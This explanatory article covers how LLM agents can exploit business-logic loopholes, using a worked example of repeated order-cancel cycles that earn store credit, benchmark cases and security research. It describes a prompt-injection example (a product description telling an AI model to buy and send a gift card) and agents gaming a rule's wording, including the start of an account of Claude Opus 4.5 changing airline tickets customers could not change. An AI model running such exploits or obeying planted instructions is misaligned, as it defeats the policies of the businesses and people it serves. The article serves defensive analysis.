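# How LLM agents exploit business-logic loopholes: valid API calls that together break a policy

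## Agents, API calls and business rules

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to pursue a task by operating other software. For example, it might look up a flight, book it, and cancel it if plans change. The airlines, shops and banks that run this other software have rules about who may cancel a booking, when a refund is due, and how much credit a customer can spend. Their servers check each request against some of these rules and refuse requests that fail. A *business-logic loophole* is a sequence of requests that each pass these checks but together break a rule of the business. Exploiting one involves no stolen password or break-in, because the business built its system to accept each kind of request in the sequence.

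### How an agent acts

People in software used the word "agent" loosely for years. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* uses a definition that the programmer Willison (2025) thought engineers had mostly come to share: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

A *tool* is an operation that the model may request. A programmer tells the model in advance each tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it needs (the details of a particular request, such as an order number). OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, includes examples such as looking up a user's account and issuing a refund for a lost order. A *tool call* is a request to use a tool, for instance `cancel_order` with the argument "order 1001".

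The model only produces text, so it cannot cancel anything by itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model writes a request in a fixed format, ordinary code outside the model performs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. The model then runs again on the updated conversation and produces either another call or a final answer.

Suppose a customer types "cancel the lamp I ordered yesterday". The model first requests a list of the customer's recent orders, which shows the lamp as order 1001, and then requests `cancel_order` for it. The server refuses because the lamp has already left the warehouse. The model can then explain the refusal to the customer or look for a tool that arranges returns. Nobody wrote this sequence of steps in advance. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), distinguishes agents from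 older automation in roughly this way, since older automation follows rules fixed in advance.

The model receives a tool's description and the results of its calls, but not the tool's code. An agent therefore learns which calls a server will reject partly from the descriptions and partly by trying them.

### What the server checks

The software an agent uses offers an *API* (application programming interface), a fixed list of requests, or calls, that it accepts from other programs. The software's *state* is everything its records hold at a given moment, such as which orders exist, whether each has shipped, what is in stock and how much credit each customer has. Some calls only read the state, but most loopholes involve calls that change it.

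*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a small simulation of this arrangement. Its fictional shop has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and seven API calls that change the database. The agent can read and change the database only through the API.

One of those calls exchanges items in a delivered order. Its code is a good example of a *per-call check*, a test that the server applies to one call, in the current state, before carrying it out. The server checks that the order exists and has the status "delivered", that the items to be swapped are in the order, and that each replacement is an available version of the same product. If the customer is paying with a gift card, the server also checks that the balance covers any difference in price. If any of these tests fails, the server returns an error message and leaves the order unchanged. Otherwise, it changes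 the status to "exchange requested".

That change of status also enforces the shop's limit of one exchange per delivered order, since a second attempt fails when the status is no longer "delivered". Code often uses status fields like this one to keep a purchase within its *workflow*, the steps the business expects it to go through. Here, an order goes from pending to processed to delivered, with a possible return or exchange at the end.

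A business's *policy* covers everything the business permits and forbids, and its code may not check all of it. In the simulated airline that Yao and colleagues also built, customers may cancel a basic economy ticket within 24 hours of booking. After that, they may cancel only if the airline cancelled the flight or their travel insurance covers the reason. This rule is written in prose in the agent's instructions, with a warning that the API does not check it.

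Some business rules are never written down. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer, Alice, who asks an airline's agent to add a checked bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds the bag and charges Bob's credit card. Its instructions required it to identify the user, and the tool required a reservation number. Neither stated that the user had to own the reservation, though any airline would regard that as a rule.

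Judging what an agent has done requires the *trace*, the ordered record of its calls, their results and the states they led to. The final state is often not enough. In about 60% of the rule-breaking runs that Quan and colleagues recorded, the final state showed no sign of the violation. In some of these runs, the agent changed a booking before the customer agreed to the change, and the booking ended up the same as if the customer had agreed first.

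### A shop that gives $10 back

Imagine an online shop whose API has three calls that change the state. The shop is an illustration, and simpler than any real one.

| Call | Per-call check | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `create_order` | The item is in stock and the card is valid | Charges the card and sets the item aside |
| `cancel_order` | The order belongs to the customer and has not shipped | Refunds the full price and puts the item back in stock |
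| `redeem_credit` | The customer's credit balance covers the amount | Spends that amount of store credit on goods |

An order of $100 or more also earns the customer $10 of store credit, which the server adds at the moment it creates the order. The owner thinks of the credit as a reward for completed purchases: buy $100 of goods, keep them, and have $10 to spend next time. Cancelling an order does not withdraw the credit. To keep the arithmetic simple, refunds arrive at once and the shop handles one call at a time. (Overlapping requests cause trouble of their own, which comes up under race conditions.)

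Now take a customer with no credit who orders a $100 lamp, cancels the order, and repeats this four more times.

| Step | Call | Result of the check | Net charge to card | Store credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | `create_order`, $100 lamp | Pass | $100 | $10 |
| 2 | `cancel_order` | Pass | $0 | $10 |
| 3 | `create_order`, $100 lamp | Pass | $100 | $20 |
| 4 | `cancel_order` | Pass | $0 | $20 |
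| 5–10 | Three more cycles | Pass each time | $0 | $50 |
| 11 | `redeem_credit`, $50 | Pass | $0 | $0 |

After one cycle, the shop has charged the card $100 and refunded $100, and the customer has $10 in credit. After *n* cycles, the net charge is 100*n* − 100*n* = 0 dollars and the credit is 10*n* dollars. Five cycles give the customer $50 in credit, which buys $50 of goods in step 11. To earn the same credit the way the owner intended, a customer placing $100 orders would first have to buy and keep $500 of goods.

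Every check in the table returned the correct result. The lamp was in stock every time because each cancellation put it back on the shelf. The card was valid. Each order belonged to the customer and had not shipped, so a full refund was due. At step 11, the customer had a balance of $50 and asked to spend $50. But none of the checks tested whether the customer had completed a purchase, even though the credit was intended for customers who did.

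The cycle can also continue past five repetitions, because each one restores everything that the checks on `create_order` and `cancel_order` depend on. It leaves behind only one more cancelled order, which no check uses, and $10 more credit, which affects only `redeem_credit` and makes its check easier to pass. So a cycle that passes the checks once will pass them again, as long as the card remains valid and the customer cancels before the lamp ships.

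Refunds from real shops can take longer. Under the retail policy in τ-bench, a refund to a gift card is immediate and any other refund takes five to seven business days. With that delay, five cycles in one afternoon would tie up $500 of the customer's money for about a week. The customer might reach the limit on their payment card, but they would get the $500 back and still have the $50.

A single cycle can also be innocent. A customer who orders a lamp, finds a nicer one elsewhere and cancels produces exactly the first two steps of the table, and may not even notice the $10 credit, which is still unearned. The formal definition in the next section is therefore based on traces and policies and does not consider the customer's motives.

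The same pattern appears in less artificial settings. When Quan and colleagues had a language model work out unwritten business rules, they directed it to look for, among other things, a series of acceptable calls whose combined effects exceed a limit. Their example is an agent that issues several compensation certificates for the same incident. In the τ-bench airline, certain customers who complain about a cancelled flight can receive a certificate worth $100 per passenger, or $300 for a family of three. A second certificate for the same flight would bring the total to $600, but the call that issues it looks the same as the first when viewed alone.

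### Whose agent makes the calls

Agents work on both sides of the counter, and the difference matters for what follows.

The *business's agent* does customer service, making calls on the business's systems for customers who write to it. According to *Agentic AI and consumers*, businesses already use agents to handle service requests and process refunds, mostly within narrow limits and often with a human to take over the harder cases. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that under UK consumer law a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee. The agent normally has the business's policy to work from. In τ-bench the policy is the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The agent may also have powers that no customer has, such as issuing compensation certificates.

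The *customer's agent* is a personal assistant that shops, books and cancels for one person. Two current examples are OpenAI's "dots" and Meta's Muse (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*). In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). Some agents stop for approval before each action, while others carry out entire workflows unsupervised, according to *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

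Personal agents do not buy much yet. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Over the same shopping days in 2025, it processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. The agents are also unreliable shoppers. Wahba describes a trial in which Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

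The invented shop's server applies the same checks to both kinds of agent, and the same eleven calls pass. The two agents are in very different positions, however. A personal assistant told to get the most out of a $100 budget works for the person who gains from the cycle. It may know the shop only through the API and may never have seen its policy. The customer's own spending limit doesn't protect the shop, because a cap of $100 per payment allows all five orders.

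The shop's service agent works for the shop, which loses money in this cycle. The agent would probably run the cycle only because a customer led it there through a series of plausible messages, first ordering the lamp, then changing their mind, then changing it back. The agent would do what the customer asked each time, and the server would accept every call, but together the calls would give away the shop's money.

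## What makes a sequence of valid calls a loophole

The lamp customer got $50 of goods for free because the server's checks did not match the owner's rules. We can define this kind of mismatch exactly with a little notation.

Write *s* for a state of the business's records and *c* for a call. The per-call check is a function *g*(*s*, *c*), which equals 1 if the server would carry out the call in that state and 0 if it would refuse. A trace starts in some state *s*₀ and then alternates calls and states:

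*s*₀, *c*₁, *s*₁, *c*₂, *s*₂, …, *c*ₙ, *s*ₙ

Here *s*₁ is the state after the server has handled *c*₁, and so on. (A full trace also includes the server's replies and any refused calls. Leaving them out keeps the notation short, and refused calls don't change the records.) The policy is a set *P* containing every trace that the business permits. A business-logic loophole is a trace that meets two conditions:

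1. *g*(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ) = 1 for every *i* from 1 to *n*, so the server accepts every call.
2. The trace is not in *P*.

The check *g* looks at one call and one state, while the policy *P* applies to the whole trace, so *g* can correctly approve every call in a trace that violates *P*. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) showed that, for LLM agents in general, tool calls that look harmless individually can cause harm together.

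The check *g* is the one the server actually runs, which may be much weaker than the best check someone could write. Whether a sequence of calls is a loophole therefore depends on the server and the policy. The same eleven calls could be a loophole at one shop, blocked by the server at a second, and allowed by the policy at a third.

### The shop in this notation

To apply the definition to the shop, we have to turn the owner's idea that credit rewards completed purchases into a rule about traces. Let *k* be the number of orders of $100 or more that the customer has placed and not cancelled, and let *r* be the total credit the customer has spent, in dollars. One reasonable rule is that a trace belongs to *P* if *r* ≤ 10*k* after every step.

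In the eleven-step trace, *r* stays at 0 through step 10, so the customer has not yet broken the policy. Step 11 raises *r* to 50 while *k* is 0, which takes the trace out of *P*. A customer who bought five lamps and kept them would reach `redeem_credit` with the same $50 balance, and *g* would return 1 for both customers. But the second customer's trace would stay in *P*, because *k* = 5 allows *r* to be as high as 50.

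The violation can also occur at the cancellation. Suppose a customer orders one lamp, spends the $10 credit immediately and then cancels. The redemption follows the rule, since *r* = 10 and *k* = 1, but the cancellation reduces *k* to 0 and breaks it. A stricter check on `redeem_credit` alone would miss this violation.

A stricter owner might object to customers even holding unearned credit. With *h* for the credit balance, that rule is *h* + *r* ≤ 10*k*. The first cancellation already breaks this rule, so the customer who innocently cancelled one lamp has produced a loophole without noticing. The owner decides which of the two rules applies, and that decision can't be inferred from the code.

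Real reward programmes have the same problem. In *Refunded but Rewarded*, Rashid and Rath (2026) studied what happened to cashback on six of their own card accounts when a purchase was refunded. One debit card issuer never adjusted the reward, so a customer could repeat the purchase and refund every billing period, up to a monthly cap. Two credit card issuers let customers redeem a reward before the refund reduced it, much like the customer who spends the $10 first. The other three took back the reward in proportion to the refund and let the balance go negative until the customer made up the difference. The sample was small and the attacker in the study is a consumer acting by hand, but the flaws would be the same for an agent.

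The three sound programmes closed the loophole by changing what a call did, without refusing any calls. Customers could still buy, redeem and return, but they then owed the reward, which put the trace back inside *P*. A business can also remove a loophole by tightening a check, or by accepting the outcome and enlarging *P* to include it.

### When nobody has settled the policy

In practice, no business has a complete list of the traces it permits. Written rules cover some traces, and obvious unwritten rules, like the one that should have protected Bob's card from Alice, cover others, but there are also traces that nobody at the business has considered.

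Suppose a customer's agent books refundable hotel rooms in three cities and cancels two of them on the last day the terms allow. Each cancellation is valid, but the two hotels may be left with empty rooms. The terms might not cover this practice, and two managers at the same hotel might disagree about whether it is forbidden. The trace is valid and harmful, but whether it lies in *P* is undecided, so calling it a loophole would assume an answer that the business hasn't given.

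Harm is a poor test of whether a sequence of calls breaks a policy. A shop can lose money on a planned sale without anyone breaking a policy, and an agent that changes a booking before getting the customer's required consent breaks one even if the customer would have agreed.

Security specialists have the same difficulty. MITRE's *Business Logic Errors*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, uses the term only for problems that require "domain-specific knowledge" or business rules to distinguish from legitimate behaviour. Automatic code analysis may find nothing, because the operations produce no clear error. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit foundation, wrote on its old wiki, "If you don't understand the business, you can't see business logic flaws."

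Rashid and Rath dealt with this by writing down a policy of their own. Their first condition is that a customer's rewards must never be worth more than the customer's net spending and the published rules justify. The second is that after a refund, the issuer must correct the reward within a bounded time. The second condition tolerates a delay that the stricter rule for the shop would forbid. (Conditions that must hold after every step are called workflow invariants, and they have a section of their own below.)

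### Faults that resemble loopholes

Read literally, the definition also covers a trace with only one call, which would include a more familiar fault, the *missing authorisation check*. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Graylog, a log management program. A user with the Reader role may create access tokens only for their own account. These tokens let software act on the account owner's behalf. In versions 6.2.0 to 6.2.3, the server checked that the caller had permission to create tokens, but not whose account the token was for. A Reader could therefore name an administrator as the owner and receive a token with the administrator's powers.

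Yang and colleagues count this as a business-logic vulnerability, and many security specialists would agree, but it differs from the lamp cycle. Nothing that happened earlier could make the Reader's request acceptable, whereas redeeming $50 of credit is fine for a customer who kept five lamps. It makes sense to reserve "loophole" for violations that depend on the combination of calls. When one call is wrong whatever came before it, as with Alice's bag, fixing the check on that call is enough.

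In *prompt injection*, someone other than the user chooses the agent's calls by planting instructions in the product pages, reviews or emails it reads as it works. For example, a line in a product description might tell any AI assistant to buy a gift card and send the code to the seller. The attacker may use a loophole but often doesn't need one, since buying a gift card is an ordinary purchase that the shop accepts. An agent can also exploit a loophole without prompt injection, since it can run the lamp cycle with no instructions from anyone except its own user.

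An agent may also *disobey a clear rule*, as the simulated airline's service agent does if it cancels a basic economy ticket without grounds. Disobedience means breaking the agent's instructions, and it can overlap with using a loophole, which is a gap between a server's checks and a business's policy. A service agent that issues two certificates for one incident after being told to issue only one has disobeyed and used a gap in the checks. A customer's agent that has never seen the business's policy can use the same gap without disobeying anyone.

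*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) makes a similar distinction using short stories. In one, a worker asked to put "some paper" in a printer can fill it, add a single sheet or refuse. Adding one sheet is the loophole, because it fits the wording of the request but defeats its purpose. In another test, models told to keep as many objects as possible had to hand over "some" of them. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, gave away exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. It had not misunderstood the request, because when asked separately, it always answered that the user wanted more than one.

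The printer story is close to *specification gaming*, which means meeting the literal wording of a goal but not its intent. Some business-logic loopholes are also specification gaming. For example, an agent that collects credit for orders it always meant to cancel follows the wording of the shop's offer but defeats its purpose. Either can also occur without the other. An agent told to find a lamp for under $50 might buy a broken one for $49, which games the customer's instruction but breaks no shop rule. The customer who cancelled one lamp without noticing the credit wasn't gaming anything, but the trace is still a loophole under the stricter rule.

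### Three hard cases

Returns are expensive for shops even when everyone is honest. Rashid and Rath cite return rates for online fashion that often exceed 30 to 40 percent. A customer's agent might order every shirt in three sizes and send two back, month after month. If the shop promises free returns within 30 days for any reason, the trace is in *P*, even if the shop dislikes it. If the terms cap returns at ten a year and the server checks only the date of each one, the eleventh return completes a loophole. Many cases are less clear, such as when the terms exclude "excessive" returns without giving a number. Returning a worn shirt as unworn is different because it makes a false statement in a single call, and Rashid and Rath exclude such claims from their definition of reward abuse.

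Whether stacking coupons is a loophole depends mostly on the wording of the offer. A customer might have one coupon for 20% off and another for $15 off, and the server might check that each is valid but not whether they may be combined. If the terms allow only one coupon per order, using both is a loophole. If the shop advertises stacking, using both is just a good deal, and Rashid and Rath likewise distinguish casual deal hunting within the published terms from abuse. Even when stacking is allowed, the order of the coupons can matter. On a $100 lamp, taking the percentage off first gives 100 × 0.8 − 15 = $65, while taking the $15 off first gives (100 − 15) × 0.8 = $68. An agent that tries both orders will find the extra $3 discount, and if the terms don't specify an order, it is unclear whether the shop would object.

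A limit enforced only by the website is easier to misjudge. Suppose the quantity menu on the shop's web page stops at two lamps, but the API accepts any number in stock. The menu runs in the customer's browser, so it isn't part of *g*, and an agent's call for five lamps passes. If the shop really limits each customer to two, that single call breaks the rule, and the fault is a missing check. Now suppose the owner moves the limit to the server, but tests only the quantity in each order. An agent can then place three orders for two lamps each, and only the combination breaks the rule. It's also possible that the shop has no such rule, and a designer ended the menu at two because it looked neat.

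### How security practice classifies these flaws

OWASP, best known for its lists of the ten most important kinds of software vulnerability, published the first such list for business logic in June 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *OWASP unveils first top 10 business logic abuse threats list* (2025). The business logic project borrows a model from the theory of computation. As OWASP (2025) explained at a conference that May, it treats business logic as a set of states, transitions between them and operations on memory, and sorts flaws by which of these goes wrong.

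The class names have since changed. The table uses the later names from *OWASP Top 10 Business Logic Abuse*, an article by Wallarm, a security company whose chief executive helped develop the list. The pairing with the June names is approximate.

| Later name | What it covers | Nearest class in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Action Limit Overrun | Repeated or overlapping requests exceed a usage limit, as when a customer uses a coupon twice | Replays of Idempotency Operations |
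| Concurrent Workflow Order Bypass | Overlapping requests skip a required step | Sequential State Bypass; Race Condition and Concurrency Issues |
| Missing Transition Validation | A workflow moves to its next step without a required check, such as an approval | Transition Validation Flaws |

Another class in the later list, Object State Manipulations, includes shipping an order before the customer has paid. The list also has a class for broken access control, which would include the Graylog fault, so it covers more than loopholes in the narrow sense.

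The lamp cycle doesn't fit neatly into any of the three classes in the table. The shop set no limit on orders or cancellations, the calls never overlapped, and no required step was missing. The cycle better matches an entry in MITRE's catalogue called Improper Enforcement of Behavioral Workflow, where Rashid and Rath also place the cashback flaws. They say it covers software that fails to update the state correctly when a workflow moves between steps. Cancelling the lamp should have changed the credit balance but didn't. MITRE reports that specialists still disagree about whether business-logic flaws are a new kind of problem or variations on known ones.

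OWASP also publishes the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of requirements for people who build or test software. It has three levels, which arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* describes as running from severe, easily exploited weaknesses at level 1 to sophisticated, unlikely threats at level 3. Version 5.0.0, reproduced in Glama's *Application Security Verification Standard Project*, includes these requirements:

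- The application processes the steps of a workflow in the expected order, without skipping any (level 1).
- The documentation states the limits that the business logic should enforce, per user and overall, and the application enforces them (level 2).
- An operation either succeeds completely or leaves the earlier state in place (level 2).
- Locks prevent customers from double-booking scarce things such as theatre seats (level 2).
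- Workflows require "realistic human timing" (level 3).

The standard also says that a business must not rely on checks in the customer's browser for security, so the business is at fault for the quantity menu.

The invented shop could meet the first two requirements and still have its loophole. Each cancellation follows its order in the expected sequence, and the shop enforces every documented limit, but the owner never thought to document a limit on credit for cancelled orders. The timing requirement suits agents poorly, because an honest shopping agent may be too fast to meet it, while an agent that waits an hour between calls could run the lamp cycle without being stopped. An earlier version of the standard, in Cornucopia's *Business Logic Security*, required human timing even at level 1.

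Older advice in OWASP's testing guide comes closer to describing the shop's mistake. According to *Testing for the Circumvention of Work Flows*, if a transaction triggers another action and then doesn't complete successfully, the application should undo that action too. The $10 credit is such an action. But a tester would have to recognise a cancelled order as an unsuccessful transaction, and the shop's records show a successful order followed by a successful cancellation.

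## Why workflow code leaves these gaps open

The lamp shop's owner would probably agree that a cancelled order should not earn credit. The shop's code allows it anyway, more because of how people build and test software than because of careless programming.

### Each check belongs to one call

A programmer writing `cancel_order` needs to check whether this customer may cancel this order now. That check naturally goes at the start of the function, and the order's record contains the facts it needs. The rule that credit is for completed purchases has no such obvious place, because it concerns ordering, cancelling and redeeming together. Even in `redeem_credit`, the balance is a single number, so $50 from five kept lamps looks the same as $50 from five cancelled ones. To tell them apart, the programmer would have to make the code look through the customer's past orders, or have the shop record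 which order earned each credit.

A similar gap appears when two calls can have the same effect but only one of them checks for violations. OWASP's testing guide describes a bulletin board that compares each new post with a list of banned words but doesn't repeat the comparison when the author edits the post. A user can post something harmless and add the banned words afterwards. The gap exists because the programmer put the check only in the code for new posts, although the policy covered anything that appears on the board.

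### Web pages hide the missing order

Each page of a shop's website offers a few buttons, and most customers press them in the order the designer intended. The shop's code can come to depend on that order without enforcing it.

*How to Shop for Free Online* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes such a gap in Interspire, a program that more than 15,000 businesses used to run online shops. A customer who chose Google Checkout went straight to Google's site to pay for the contents of the cart. The shop created an order only after Google reported the payment, and the order listed whatever the cart held at that moment. A shopper could pause the browser before the payment page, send the shop a call that added expensive items to the cart, and then pay only for the cheap item that was there originally. This worked because the shop's code didn't block changes to the cart during checkout.

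An agent that uses an API has no web pages to guide it through the steps. Its tool list might describe `add_item`, `check_out` and `pay` side by side, and it can call them in any order the server accepts.

### Nobody owns the connection

In a larger shop, one team might build cancellations and another rewards. The first team tests that a cancelled lamp goes back into stock and the customer gets a refund. The second tests that a $100 order earns $10. Both features work, and each team could reasonably assume the other had dealt with rewards for cancelled orders.

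The problem is worse between companies, which usually can't read each other's code. Wang and colleagues studied shops that take payments through outside services such as PayPal and Amazon. In NopCommerce, another program for running shops, a customer could pay through Amazon, which then sent the shop a signed notice of the payment. The researchers set up a test shop for an imaginary seller, Jeff, and an Amazon seller account for another, Mark. They placed an order with Jeff, paid Mark's account, which they controlled, and had Amazon send the notice to Jeff's shop. The shop checked that the notice came from Amazon and matched an unpaid order, but it didn't check who had received the money, so it marked the order as paid. Amazon allowed the notice of a payment to Mark to go to Jeff's shop, while the shop treated any notice it received as being about its own money.

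Wang and colleagues left cancellations for future work. They wondered whether a customer could pay for a $1 order and a $10 order, cancel the $1 order and get $10 back.

### Too many sequences to test

Programmers mostly test a workflow by following the steps a customer would take and trying a few mistakes they expect, such as an expired card. They can't test every other sequence of calls, because the number of possible sequences grows too quickly as the sequences get longer.

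If a shop's API has 12 calls that change state, its programmers have 12 per-call checks to write. But those calls can form 12 × 12 = 144 ordered pairs, including a call followed by itself, and 12⁴ = 20,736 sequences of four. In general, *m* calls give *m*ⁿ sequences of length *n*.

Testing all the pairs would still miss the lamp loophole. The first rule in the last section limits spent credit to $10 for each large order the customer hasn't cancelled, and a new customer needs at least three calls to break it. The lamp shop's three calls make 3³ = 27 sequences of three, and exactly two of them break the rule: order → cancel → redeem, and order → redeem → cancel. In the shop with 12 calls, those two would be among 12³ = 1,728 sequences.

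At one sequence per second, a computer could run all 20,736 sequences of four calls in less than six hours. But each call also has arguments, such as the item or the amount. With only ten sensible choices of arguments for each call, there are 120⁴ sequences, or about 207 million, which would take more than six years to run. Detecting a wrong result would also require the rule that the owner never wrote down.

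### Searching for logic flaws before agents

Between 2010 and 2014, three groups of researchers tried to automate this search, each handling the missing rule in a different way.

*Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues, 2010) describes how to infer an application's rules from normal use. The researchers recorded people using an application as its designers intended, then used software to find conditions that always held, such as "the user is an administrator whenever this page runs". Many of these were coincidences, so the researchers' tool, Waler, kept a condition only if the code enforced it on at least one path or if it required the user's login session to match the database. Waler then searched for another path that broke the condition.

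They tried it on four public applications, where it found about 30 new vulnerabilities, and on eight that students had written for a class, where it found 18. All of these appeared within the first three levels of a six-level search. Many were missing authorisation checks rather than loopholes in the narrow sense used here. One forum, for instance, hid the "delete" link from ordinary users but still carried out any delete requests they sent.

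The method works only if the programmer enforced the rule somewhere. One of the public applications ignored the password when a user logged in, and Waler reported nothing because it had no correct path to compare with. Waler would probably miss the lamp loophole for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues wrote the rule themselves. In short, a shop may mark an item as paid only if the customer has paid that shop the right price for that item, and one payment may cover only one item. They modelled Interspire's four payment methods as ten calls and used a program called Poirot to search for sequences that broke a slightly simpler version of the rule. With sequences limited to six calls, Poirot found every flaw they had already found in Interspire by hand, in about six minutes per payment method. It also found an easier version of one attack.

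Showing that no flaws remained was much harder. After the researchers corrected the known flaws in the model, Poirot took about 15 minutes to rule out violations using up to four calls across all the payment methods, and nearly five hours for up to five calls. When they tried six, their desktop computer ran out of memory. Many of the known attacks took five or six calls.

The researchers also tested real shops, with a lawyer's guidance, and made sure the shops lost no money. At Buy.com, they reused the payment token from one order to get a $5.99 alcohol tester without paying. When they wrote to confess and offered to pay, customer service replied that its records showed they had already been billed. They placed at least eight orders with real shops during the study, and only one shop noticed a payment problem.

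Pellegrino and Balzarotti (2014), in *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications*, tested seven shop programs without the source code. They recorded six shopping trips in each program, and their software identified which steps always happened, which never happened twice, and which values passed from one page to the next. It then generated tests that repeated, skipped or interrupted those steps, or moved a value from one customer's session to another's. Their rule, similar to Wang and colleagues', was that if the shop confirms an order, the customer must have agreed to buy the item and paid the shop its price.

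Of 3,145 tests, 909 seemed to break the rule. The researchers inspected the shops' internal records and found that in 849 of them the shop had only displayed the wrong message. The other 60 exposed ten new flaws, five of which let a customer pay less or nothing. In one, a customer could buy something cheap, save the web address that led from PayPal back to the shop, fill a new cart with expensive goods, and reuse the saved address. The shop treated the second order as paid, and this kept working until PayPal's token expired.

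So even simple automated tests could find serious flaws in widely used software, provided that someone supplied the rule and checked the results.

### Boredom as a limit

Some loopholes survive because exploiting them is not worth a person's time. Suppose a shop gives 10 cents of credit per order and doesn't take it back when the order is cancelled. A person who needs two minutes for each cycle earns $3 of credit an hour, and few people would bother. An agent that needs ten seconds earns $36 an hour. If running the agent costs two cents per cycle, or $7.20 an hour, the customer keeps $28.80 of that.

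The shop may never have limited cancellations because customers had always got bored before making many. *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows*, a guide from the security company Palo Alto Networks, says more broadly that businesses base revenue projections on customers who act at a human pace. OWASP's timing requirement turns that assumption into a check, but few businesses would think to write the assumption into their policies.

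### When the rule is in a prompt

The rules discussed so far were missing from code. A business that uses an agent for customer service may also move rules from its code into the agent's prompt, as the τ-bench airline does with its cancellation rule. In the notation of the last section, this weakens *g*, which includes only the server's checks, and leaves *P* unchanged.

Code applies a rule the same way every time. If `cancel_order` compares the booking time with the current time to enforce a 24-hour limit, it will refuse to cancel a ticket booked 25 hours ago, however the customer phrases the request. A model interprets the rule in each conversation, alongside the customer's messages, and may reach a different conclusion. With one model, Quan and colleagues exposed 6 bugs when they tested each rule without any special conversational strategy, and 89 when they used such strategies.

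This makes a passed test less reassuring. If a model applies a rule correctly in 99% of conversations, each independent of the others, a single test will probably pass. But a customer who starts 50 conversations has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of getting a forbidden cancellation at least once.

A prompt can also close some gaps. A service agent that has just cancelled four lamps for the same customer has the whole exchange in its context and might question the fifth, which no check in the shop's code would do. But if the customer opens a new chat for each lamp, the agent has only one order and one cancellation in its context unless it looks up the account's history. The customer's own agent may also call the API directly, and a rule that exists only in the service agent's prompt can't stop that.

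### Are these just ordinary bugs?

There is a good case that agents add nothing new to these loopholes. OWASP's testing guide, which predates LLM agents, describes customers who start purchases and cancel them to build up loyalty points, almost exactly as in the lamp cycle. Wang and colleagues carried out their attacks with a web browser, free debugging tools and a little money. The vendors fixed every flaw the researchers reported, and Amazon released corrected software for one of them within 15 days. Once someone knows about a loophole, an ordinary script can exploit it thousands of times without a language model.

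Good designs for reward schemes also exist. NCC Group's *Treat your points as cash* recommends double-entry bookkeeping, in which every point a customer receives comes out of another account. The total number of points stays fixed, so the business can raise an alert if it changes. The alert wouldn't stop the lamp cycle, because the shop itself awards the credit and the total stays the same. But a shop that records each award as a transfer linked to an order can easily reverse the transfer when the customer cancels.

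However, competence offers less protection than this argument implies. Felmetsger and colleagues' students had a written specification that included security rules, and six of their eight applications still had logic flaws. Amazon and Buy.com presumably employed capable programmers. A designer can easily avoid a known loophole but has to think of it first, and the counting example shows how many sequences there are to consider.

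Agents also make loopholes easier to find. A script can only exploit a loophole that somebody has already found. In 2011, finding such loopholes took four researchers who understood payment systems. Yang and colleagues gave agents at most 20 minutes and $5 for each attempt to find a business-logic flaw in real software, and the best agent succeeded 23% of the time.

The number of attempts matters even when nobody is looking for a flaw. Suppose one shopping session in a million happens to trigger a loophole. This would happen about once every three years at a shop with 1,000 sessions a day, and every ten days at one with 100,000. Such accidents will become regular if agents start many more sessions or try more unusual sequences within each one.

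This part of the reply is still mostly a forecast, because agents do only a tiny share of online shopping. Repeated attempts may also use the same approaches. When Yang and colleagues allowed more time and money for difficult flaws, only 8 of 160 attempts succeeded. A shop can also use agents to test its own API before customers' agents arrive.

The objection is right that the flaw is in the shop's system and that the same fix works whether a person, a script or an agent makes the calls. But agents change which flaws are worth fixing. Ignoring the 10-cent loophole was probably sensible in 2011, whereas one agent running all day at ten seconds per cycle could now collect $864 in credit from it.

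## Following the wording of a rule against its purpose

The customer in the lamp shop example broke a rule that the owner had never written down. Written rules can also leave gaps when they forbid one way of reaching a result but not another. The best-documented example involves Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. As a simulated airline's service agent, it found two ways to change tickets that customers were not supposed to be able to change.

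### The simulated airline

The airline first appeared in τ-bench and returned in an updated version, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). It has 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 test tasks. In each task, a second language model plays the customer. Its instructions, which the agent can't see, cover who the customer is, what they want and what they would accept instead. The agent talks to the customer and makes API calls. A program then compares the database with the one that the correct calls would have produced, and the agent scores zero if there is any difference.

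This grading works only if each task has one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote the original tasks to meet this condition, and checked many of them by running a model on them repeatedly. But if a policy has two reasonable readings, an agent can follow one and still score zero.

Three parts of the policy matter here:

- Changing flights: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." Customers with other tickets may change flights if they keep the same origin, destination and type of trip.
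- Changing cabin: unless the customer has already flown part of the trip, "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". The customer pays any increase in price and gets back any decrease.
- Cancelling: business-class customers may cancel for any reason. Others need one of the grounds already described, such as having booked within the last 24 hours.

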